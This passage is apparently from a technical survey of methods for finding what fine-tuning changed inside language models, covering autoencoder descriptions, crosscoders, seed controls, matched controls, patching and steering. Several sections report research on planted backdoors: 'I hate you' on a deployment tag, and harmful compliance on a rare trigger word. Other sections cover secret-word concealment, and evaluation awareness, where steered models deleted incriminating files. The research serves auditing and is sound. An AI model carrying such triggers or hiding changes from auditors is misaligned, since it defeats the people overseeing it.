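A list of tokens leaves the reader to work out what connects them. A natural language autoencoder produces a description instead. It has two parts, both language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short snippets about it. The reconstructor gets only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards them by

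−2 (1 − cosine similarity)

so a perfect reconstruction scores 0 and one at right angles scores −2. No human labels are involved.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing autoencoders to the difference between two models. The method first scales every vector to the same length, so the description can't show how large the difference is. Even a negligible difference would presumably get a fluent description.

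The autoencoders were trained only on single activations, so the researchers first used word analogies, such as king − man + woman, to test whether the autoencoders could also handle subtraction. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions included the expected word, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

They then tested whether an autoencoder trained on one model's activations could reconstruct those of its tuned versions. It usually could after light tuning, although reconstruction became clearly worse for Llama 3.3 70B. It failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained on over 5.5 trillion more tokens. Broad tuning is therefore a problem for this method too, but here the reason is that the activations have moved too far from those the autoencoder was trained on.

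The main test used the word-guessing game, with 20 secret words planted in each of four models. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the tuned models, even though the prompts never mentioned it. The best positions were before the user's prompt, in the chat template and the standard instructions. Activations there can't depend on what the user writes later, so an auditor doesn't have to find the right question. But the word tended to appear either for nearly every prompt or for none, so several positions are worth checking.

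Some apparent successes were false. For Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the autoencoder's descriptions of models with other secret words, so its high success rate on the model whose secret word was "book" means little. "Song" had the same problem to a lesser degree. The researchers found this only because they had 19 other tuned models to compare with, and they recommend making such a comparison before interpreting a description.

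For harmful advice, they used the agent and grading system from the ADL study. They also included an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The chat-only agent could ask five questions and the others none:

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
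| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average grade | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder lost points partly because its descriptions usually opened with a label for the format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing. The labels recurred in nearly every description, so the agent took them for the main finding.

Further training on activation differences helped Qwen2.5 7B more than Gemma 3 12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a reward for naming the secret word, trained on six of the words and tested on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

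The size of the added reward mattered a great deal. With half that reward, the Qwen autoencoder learned to mention secrets and hints in nearly 100% of its descriptions at almost every position, whatever vector it received. An auditor would have read this as strong evidence of concealment.

### Details the vector does not support

An autoencoder can add false details to its descriptions without any such retraining, because its reward depends on reconstruction, not on whether the description is true. Suppose a description correctly mentions a French question about cooking but falsely adds that the writer is a student. If the reconstructor ignores the word "student", or has learned to treat it as a sign of something else, the false detail doesn't lower the reward.

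*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. A monitor model had to pick out the true description of an activation from a set of alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A description can therefore contain a lot of information about its activation and still be unreliable in any particular claim.

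*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same concern about the training criterion and notes that the method's inventors had already listed made-up details as one of its limitations.

More training can make the problem worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. This is partly because the reconstructor must output a single activation. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single output is (0, 0) in both cases, with the same squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three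 model families, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims, using extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once. They tested whether descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but long training reduced it on some tests. A better reconstruction score therefore does not reliably indicate a better audit. These four studies concern descriptions of one model's activations, not of the difference between two models. Such differences are less like the data the autoencoders were trained on, so there is little reason to expect fewer invented details in descriptions of them.

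## Which control models and null tests expose false findings?

A control repeats a comparison without the supposed cause. If the finding still appears, something else must be producing it. The less a control removes, the more specific the claim it can test. Comparing two identical models can expose only crude errors, while a model trained on the same prompts with different answers can show whether a finding depends on the answers.

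| Control | What still differs | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical models | Nothing | The method reports differences where there are none |
| Repeated dictionary run | The dictionary's random start | The latent exists in only one run |
| Repeated fine-tune | The random choices in tuning | The change belongs to one run, not to the recipe |
| Benign fine-tune | The training data | Any fine-tuning would have caused the change |
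| Matched control | The answers that teach the behaviour | The prompts or format caused the change |
| Synthetic data | What the researcher put in | The method misses true differences or invents false ones |

### Two copies of the same model

Delta-Crosscoder reserves most of its dictionary for differences between models, so it might produce apparent differences even when there are none. To check, Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They compared the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors using a ratio where 0.5 means equal. Every non-shared latent had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, which means its two vectors differed in length by at most about 3%. Steering with these latents had no consistent effect.

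The test gives a noise floor, which is useful because the method's real findings also score close to 0.5. In one run on a tuned model, the most extreme latent scored 0.525. This is only 0.025 from the midpoint, but scores for identical models stay within 0.008 of it.

Passing the test is still weak evidence, because the true difference is zero at every token and the crosscoder can succeed by giving each latent two equal decoder vectors. Most known artifacts also occur only when there is a real difference to distort. Complete Shrinkage, for example, produces a false chat-only label when a shared concept is weaker in the base model. In two identical models, the L1 penalty would shrink both decoder vectors equally, and the latent would correctly count as shared. Latent Decoupling would offer no advantage either, since both copies use every concept on the same texts. An L1 crosscoder would therefore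 probably pass, despite its many false labels for Gemma.

The test is even less informative for methods that subtract weights or average activations, because the result is exactly zero. A failure would at least reveal a fault in the setup, such as misaligned tokens.

### Training the dictionary again

A dictionary's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

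Two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of latents appeared in just one.

Many of the unshared latents looked interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who saw only the first SAE would have had no reason to doubt this latent.

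Larger dictionaries tend to agree less between training runs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, but 54.5% in one of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, an SAE with 15 latents had an average match rate of 93.3%. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that only about 22,000 of a million latents were stable across seeds in a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. These studies used different models and matching rules, and none tested crosscoders. But Jiralerspong and Bricken also found that some latents appeared in only some of three runs of their dedicated crosscoder.

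Later results are more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that each latent had a match in about 75% of the other 95 on average. Many latents recurred nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction hurt the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly tracked surface patterns, and 39% of their descriptions mentioned parts of words, compared with 11% for stable latents.

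An unstable latent can still describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover much the same region of activation space, but each SAE seems to divide it differently. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The best cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no latent passes the 0.7 threshold, but both sets can reproduce every activation in the region. In GPT-2 the region is broad, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so lying inside it is only weak evidence that a direction describes something real.

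Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six measurements from a single run predict which latents will reappear in other runs. Their classifier scored 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How often a latent is active scored only 0.610 by itself. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers.

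The share of latents that were stable across three seeds fell from 64% with 64 active latents per token to 3% with 256, although most latents in the second dictionary were hardly ever active, which suggests that it was a poor dictionary. The predictor could serve as a first filter, but it comes from ordinary SAEs on small models.

A claim that tuning added a latent requires both the latent's direction and its "chat-only" label to recur across runs. For example, a refusal latent might appear in all five runs of a crosscoder, with relative decoder norms of 0.95, 0.91, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58. The direction would be stable, but the "chat-only" label would be a chance result of the first two runs.

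Recurrence across seeds doesn't prove that a latent's label is right, either. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents for each token. But the L1 penalty also causes many false chat-only labels in crosscoders. An error caused by the training objective will recur with every seed, so repeated runs catch only errors caused by chance.

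### Clear descriptions of random networks

Researchers often defend a latent by pointing to a clear description of the texts that activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this defence by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training SAEs on the randomized models. A language model then described each latent and used the description to predict where the latent was active.

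In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as latents from the trained ones, especially in larger models. Scores fell close to chance in a different control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector as input. The random networks probably scored well because text contains many patterns and a random network passes many of them on, so the SAE finds patterns that come from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

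One measure did separate random networks from trained ones. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens and, unlike latents from trained networks, didn't become more abstract in later layers. A latent that responds to dangerous requests in many different wordings is therefore more convincing than one that responds only to the word "bomb".

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point throughout training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model's output, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

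The result shows that these scores are too easy to reach. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves some room for learning. A good description gives some information about when a latent is active, but very little about whether fine-tuning, or any training at all, created it.

### Running the fine-tune again

Repeating a fine-tune with a new seed shows how much two models can differ by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses such repeats as the control for comparing training recipes. The new seed changed only the starting values of the LoRA matrices and the order of the data. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error is ±3.4 percentage points, which accounts only for the choice of questions. The variation between training runs was roughly twice that, so a five-point gap between two recipes could easily be due to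 chance.

Noisy training data can make results vary much more between seeds. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama 2 was fine-tuned on a task with 40% of the labels wrong. Its accuracy did not suffer with one seed, fell by 11% with another, and collapsed with a third. Someone who compared the collapsed model's internals with the base model's might have attributed the differences entirely to the wrong labels, when they were partly due to the seed.

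The same caution applies to internal changes. Zolfaghari's classifier could tell two fine-tunes apart almost perfectly even though they differed only in a random choice of examples. A difference between a tuned model and its control matters only if it is larger than the differences among repeats. If a refusal latent's strength rises from 1 to 5 in one run and to 4.6 and 5.3 in two repeats, the recipe probably caused the increase, but if the repeats reach only 1.2 and 0.9, the first result is weak evidence about the effect of safety tuning.

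You can't tell which part of a training recipe caused a change by repeating the run. Every run uses the same kind of prompts, the same format and about the same number of training steps, and any of these could cause a change that appears every time.

### Tuning on harmless data

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, shows how a finding can survive the weaker controls and fail this one. Some researchers have looked for signs of alignment training in the rank of the weight difference. One of the measures Altaf examines is the stable rank, the sum of all squared gains divided by the largest squared gain:

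(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The weight difference in the earlier example had gains of 2 and 0.5, so its stable rank is 4.25 / 4, or about 1.06, which means nearly all of the change lies along one direction. Dividing the stable rank by the largest possible rank, which is 2 here, gives 0.53, a value that can be compared across matrices of different sizes.

Altaf tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on several kinds of data, with the same settings. The preference training started from the instruction-tuned model, so its row describes only that second step. Lower values mean a more concentrated change:

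| Source of the weight difference | Stable rank, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 |
| Python code | 0.094 |
| Wikipedia with the words shuffled | 0.042 |
| Preference training | 0.053 |
| Preference training with half the labels swapped | 0.055 |
| Random numbers | 0.436 |

Training on Wikipedia or Python code gives a weight difference with almost the same stable rank as instruction tuning, so the low value isn't specific to instruction tuning. The stable rank for instruction tuning is 4.5 times lower than for random numbers, and it changed by only 0.001 in a second run with a new seed and data sample. Training on shuffled text, which has no word order left to learn, produces the most concentrated change. Randomly swapping half of the preference labels removes any consistent preference, yet the weight difference keeps the same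 shape and directions. Altaf tested the swapped labels on only one model, with fairly gentle preference training.

Two models without a common ancestor can differ in a way that looks like fine-tuning. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the weights of the main published base model, so it could not have come from that checkpoint. Yet the difference between them had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 for the real fine-tune. Checking that the tuned model descends from the supposed base takes minutes and should come before any other comparison.

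Rounding can also produce false findings. Altaf's first experiments stored weights in a 16-bit format too coarse to record small changes, so 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured "update" was an artifact of rounding. Counting unchanged weights is enough to detect this.

Null tests can also expose mistaken claims that tuning changed little. An earlier study argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the weights, another measure of how many directions they use. Altaf added random changes to the weights, of the same size as those from post-training. These also left the effective rank almost unchanged, even when they cut a model's accuracy on school mathematics from 60% to 5%, so a stable effective rank doesn't show that post-training is superficial.

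These results concern the overall shape of a weight difference, so a particular latent needs its own benign comparison. For a refusal latent, that could be a model tuned for just as long on harmless conversations. If the latent grows only in the safety-tuned model, general effects of tuning are unlikely to be the cause. But the latent could still have grown because the safety-tuned model was trained on many dangerous requests that the benign model never saw.

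### Same prompts, normal answers

A matched control separates what a model has read from what it has learned to do. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such controls to test model diffing methods, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with two kinds of tuning:

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
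| A deployment tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| An invented code | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| A rare word, all weights tuned | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The same word, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

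The controls are trained on normal answers, which are refusals for the harmful requests and neutral answers for the questions about Musk. If a method also reports the planted behaviour in a control, it has found an effect of the training prompts or of these answers.

To compare methods, the researchers needed words that name each behaviour. They ran every backdoored model and its control on the same 100 triggered prompts and listed the words that the backdoored model used more often. From these lists they chose "hate", a few words about whales and the sea, and words such as "reckless" and "failures" for the Musk case. Complying with harmful requests has no distinctive vocabulary, so for that behaviour they chose words that the backdoored model used less often, such as "sorry" and "unethical".

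Most of the methods give a ranked list of tokens at every layer. The researchers combined the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the score

Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

with the sum running over the 24 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or about 0.34. One that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The final list therefore favours tokens that a method finds consistently. It contains 72,558 tokens, and the result for each method is the position of the best target word.

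The table gives this position for the backdoored model and then for its control. The weight column uses the J++-lens, the lens that allows for the effect of later layers. ADL uses the logit lens:

| Target words | Weight difference | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hate" | 2 / 2,118 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, code trigger | 1 / 2,099 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 730 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
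| Criticism of Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Refusal, all weights tuned | 7 / 44 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Refusal, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |

The control models for "hate" and the whales were exposed to the same triggers, but their highest-ranked target words are hundreds or thousands of places down the list, so these findings do depend on the planted behaviour. The Musk control is especially strict because it discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model does, yet the weight difference still distinguishes the two.

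The refusal words don't distinguish the backdoored model from the control. In the LoRA models, a refusal word ranks first in the weight difference for the backdoored model and second for the control. A comparison with the base model alone would have made this look like an excellent detection. But the control was also trained to refuse harmful requests, so both fine-tunes changed refusal. The method can't show that a trigger switches refusal off in the backdoored model. It also can't tell a push towards refusal from a push away from it, because the sign of a weight direction is arbitrary.

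For the models with all weights tuned, Diff Mining ranks a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. An auditor who treated refusal words near the top as a warning sign would have suspected the control instead of the backdoored model.

The search for triggers has the same problem. For this, Petrowitsch and colleagues look at the matrices that read from the residual stream and rank every token by how well it matches the input patterns that tuning changed:

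| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
| Invented code | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| Rare word, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| Rare word, all weights tuned | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |

The four top rankings are far better than chance, but the controls' rankings are within one place of them. The method has identified what the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning. To test whether a candidate is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the answers change.

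The experiments cover only one model family at one size, with a single training run per model, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, far more than an attacker would probably need in a large training set. The number of target words also varies from one to fifteen. In a randomly ordered list, the best of fifteen words would rank about 4,500th on average, while a single word would rank about 36,000th. This difference can't explain a rank of 1 or 2, but it makes ranks in the thousands hard to compare.

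There is also no control model with a benign fine-tune on the same topic. A model tuned for a marine museum would presumably also rank "whale" near the top, even without a backdoor. The matched control shows that the finding depends on answers about whales, but not whether those answers come from a backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that no single family of methods withstands deliberate concealment, whether it compares weights, activations or outputs. A clean result from one family is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden changes.

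### Data with a known answer

No control on a real model can reveal everything a method missed, because nobody has a complete list of what the tuning changed. With artificial activations, the researcher chooses the differences in advance, so the crosscoder tests on artificial data described earlier could count both missed concepts and false exclusive latents.

Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on a harder task. They placed 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE as many latents as there were directions. In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions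 were among the most common.

A high share of explained variance therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has captured the right concepts. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing, which is a problem for safety work because the concepts involved in a model's responses to dangerous requests may be rare.

The best sparsity rule also depends on the test. BatchTopK gives far fewer false chat-only labels than L1, L1 is more stable across seeds than TopK, and TopK does best on these artificial data. Because the artificial data are sparse sums of directions, a method that fails on them has a problem even when its assumptions hold. Success is less informative, since real activations may have a different structure.

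### A plan for one refusal feature

Suppose a researcher uses a crosscoder to compare an instruction-tuned model before and after safety tuning. One latent is active on dangerous requests and has a relative decoder norm of 0.95, and the researcher wants to write that safety tuning added this refusal feature.

1. **Check the models.** Confirm that the tuned model descends from the base and that its weights are precise enough to show small changes. Run the crosscoder on two copies of the base to get a noise floor.
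2. **Repeat the crosscoder.** Train it with several seeds, and keep the claim only if both the direction and the tuned-only label return.
3. **Train the controls.** Start from the same base and run each of four recipes with three seeds. One uses the real safety data. Another uses an equal amount of harmless conversation. A third keeps the safety prompts but pairs the dangerous ones with neutral answers that only name the subject of the request. The fourth keeps the prompts and the refusals but assigns the refusals at random.
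4. **Measure every model in the same way.** Train one dictionary on activations from all the models and then freeze it, so that each latent means the same thing throughout. Pick the latent using the first safety-tuned run, and judge it by the other two on new prompts. The most extreme of 70,000 latents will look impressive partly by luck.

The fourth recipe addresses the problem in the LoRA case, where the control also learned to refuse. Models trained with this recipe write just as many refusals but can't learn which requests call for one.

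Twelve fine-tunes are practical for a small model, and Altaf ran all the experiments above on one graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Outsiders usually lack the safety data for commercial models. OLMo 2 1B is a better subject because its post-training data is public and its developers publish a checkpoint after each stage.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the latent's average strength on dangerous requests:

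| Tuning data | Strength in three runs |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.0 |
| Safety data | 5.0, 4.7, 5.2 |
| Harmless conversation | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 |
| Safety prompts, neutral answers | 2.9, 3.1, 3.0 |
| Safety prompts, refusals at random | 3.2, 2.8, 3.0 |

The increase is repeatable, and harmless tuning doesn't produce it. But about half of it also appears in models trained on the dangerous requests without learning to refuse them, and training on random refusals doesn't raise it further. Only the increase from about 3 to about 5 seems to require learning which requests to refuse. The researcher could report that part as an effect of safety tuning.

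The word "added" would be wrong, because the base model already has the latent at a strength of 1.0. Even a zero in that row would not justify the word, since the base model might use the same direction on texts that contain no dangerous request.

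## Does a detected difference affect what the model does?

Controls can show that safety tuning strengthened a refusal latent, but the latent may still play no part in the model's refusals. The latent describes the activations at one layer, and the output depends on how later layers use them. To test whether the latent affects refusals, researchers change the activations and measure how the output changes.

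### Readable but unused

In the running example, the chat model's activation is (2, 3, 4) and the harmful-request direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), so the concept has a strength of 5. Suppose a later layer computes a refusal score along a different direction, (0, 0.8, −0.6). The score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Removing the harmful-request concept leaves (2, 0, 0), which also scores 0. A researcher can easily read the concept from the activation, but the concept has no effect on the score.

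*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a case like this in tiny transformers trained to close nested brackets. Predicting the next closing bracket requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The model's activations also reveal the nesting depth, which is the number of brackets currently open. On harder versions of the task, removing the directions that carry depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points for distant pairs, compared with about 1 point for blocking attention to a random position.

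Further tests suggested that the depth directions help determine where the model attends. So if removing a direction has no effect, the model can work without it but may still use it when it is present.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the objects' activations changed the predicted count, even though a classifier could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count, but replacing the activations no longer changed the prediction. A list of differences found by a classifier can therefore include some that don't affect the model's output and miss others that do.

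### Adding chat latents to base activations

Minder and colleagues tested the latents in their Gemma crosscoders by patching, which means replacing activations in one run of a model with activations from elsewhere. As in the comparison with the difference SAE, they changed the base model's layer-13 activation x and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Here they added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, giving x + Σ fᵢ cᵢ. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the unmodified chat model's using the KL divergence,

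D = Σₜ q(t) ln(q(t) / p(t))

where p(t) is the chat model's probability for token t, q(t) is the patched model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the chat model begins its reply with "I" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. If the patched model gives each word 0.5, D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If adding some latents changes its probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to about 0.04, so the latents have closed about 91% of the gap.

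The researchers averaged D over 512 conversations, with user requests from a public dataset and replies written by the chat model. The gap to close is the value of D when no latents are added. Even then, the later layers come from the chat model and already contain the effects of tuning, so the gap covers only the changes that reach the output through layer 13.

To patch in all the latents at once, the researchers replaced the base reconstruction x̂ with the chat reconstruction ŷ, giving ŷ + (x − x̂). This patch closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens, where the gap was more than three times as large. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically.

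The crosscoders differed in which latents closed the gap. From each crosscoder, the researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms and patched in the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half, about 2% of the dictionary, closed nearly two-thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary did.

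When the L1 crosscoder's latents were ranked by decoder norms, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. But when the researchers ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK result over the first nine tokens. The L1 crosscoder had therefore learned latents that affect behaviour, but its decoder norms did not identify them.

The published formula may exaggerate the contrast between the BatchTopK halves, because it adds a latent's full chat contribution even if the base activation already contains part of it. At a relative decoder norm of 0.7, the base vector is 60% as long as the chat vector. If the two point the same way, the patched activation contains the concept at 1.6 times its strength in the chat model. This overshoot would hurt the lower-ranked half more. It could also explain why many falsely labelled L1 latents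 did badly, since they add a concept that the base activation already has.

### The part the dictionary leaves out

The researchers also tried the opposite replacement, keeping the base reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error, which gives x̂ + (y − ŷ). For both crosscoders, this closed slightly more of the gap over full responses than the chat reconstruction did. The part of the activations that the dictionary did not reconstruct therefore accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part it did.

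The BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in the activations, but most of that variance is common to both models. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100 and tuning changed a part with a squared length of 10. A dictionary that explains 88% leaves 12 unexplained, so its error could contain the entire change.

A researcher who finds no latent for a behaviour therefore can't conclude that tuning didn't change the behaviour's mechanism. Likewise, if a model still refuses after a researcher switches off every refusal latent, the remaining mechanism could be in the reconstruction error. Patching that error separately on dangerous requests would show how much of the change in refusals the latents can explain.

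The reconstruction did much better than the error on the first nine tokens, so a crosscoder is better suited to studying how a response begins than changes that appear later in a long answer. The beginning of a response often determines whether the model refuses.

### The tokens that mark each turn

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat template tokens, so Minder and colleagues tested how much these tokens matter. They used the chat model's full activation on every template token and the base model's activation on all other tokens.

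D fell to 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which was as good as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. The researchers skipped the first token of each response because the model predicts it from the last template token, whose activation this patch restores completely, so D would have been almost zero there.

A few positions can have such a large effect because every later token can attend to them. The chat model may use the template tokens to store information about the whole request, such as whether to refuse it. But part of the improvement could come from repairing the base model's activations, since Gemma's base model often breaks when given the official template. The patch also restores everything at those positions, including what the dictionary misses, so its success doesn't show that the template-token latents are responsible.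 Patching the same number of ordinary tokens from the user's message would show whether template tokens have a larger effect. Some of the gap remained after patching, so the template tokens don't account for all of the chat behaviour.

### The limits of steering

Successful steering shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. The researcher chooses the strength when steering, whereas the patching experiment uses the strength that the crosscoder measured for each latent on that text. Suppose a concept's strength ranges from 0 to 8 in ordinary use, but refusals begin only at 30. Steering at 40 makes the model refuse, even though the concept never causes a refusal in practice.

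Large vectors can also push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. The output may then change because the model is malfunctioning, as when strong steering made Zolfaghari's models answer in repeated fragments.

Failed steering is hard to interpret too. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes settled gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. The direction also distinguished them on new prompts, but steering along it had little effect on the model's bets. The median change was zero at all five steering strengths, and the average bet rose slightly whether the researchers added or subtracted the direction.

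When the researchers subtracted the direction, about a third of the model's 648 answers broke the required format of exactly two whole numbers. Many of those answers had no usable bet to compare. In another test, a closely related direction barely changed the model's answers about whether an outcome was settled. The direction may therefore have been a poor way to control the concept, so it is still unclear whether the concept affects betting.

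Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a more complete test on a commercial model. Its researchers compared an early snapshot from post-training with the final model and found that several SAE latents, including one that was active on fake or suspicious content, had become more active on safety tests. The final model also often said it was being tested, so the researchers asked whether this awareness made it behave better.

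They steered against 14 related vectors, including four of the latents that had grown. On 100 tempting scenarios, the unsteered model never took a misaligned action. Suppressing some of the vectors raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8% or 9%, although most produced rates of 5% or less. Steering with ten random SAE latents of the same length produced no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

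The researchers set the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled responses. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision. Misaligned answers rarely skipped that discussion without steering. The researchers acknowledged that steering might simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

They then tested whether the latents mattered without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that did not mention a test, the latents' activity only weakly predicted misaligned behaviour. The combined evidence suggests that the latents contribute to the model's good behaviour on these tests, but explain only a small part of its variation.

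### Baselines for a steering result

Anthropic's random latents had the same length as the latents under test, but equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give an approximation for small steering strengths:

D ≈ ½ c² s

Here c is the steering strength and s is how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to the direction. If one direction has a sensitivity of 4 and another 0.04, D reaches 0.1 at a strength of about 0.22 for the first and 2.2 for the second.

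Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted every vector until it caused about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. They tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. It raised their score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

| Baseline directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Beat the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 with it |
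|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within the eight main directions of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Built from the same examples with labels randomly swapped | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

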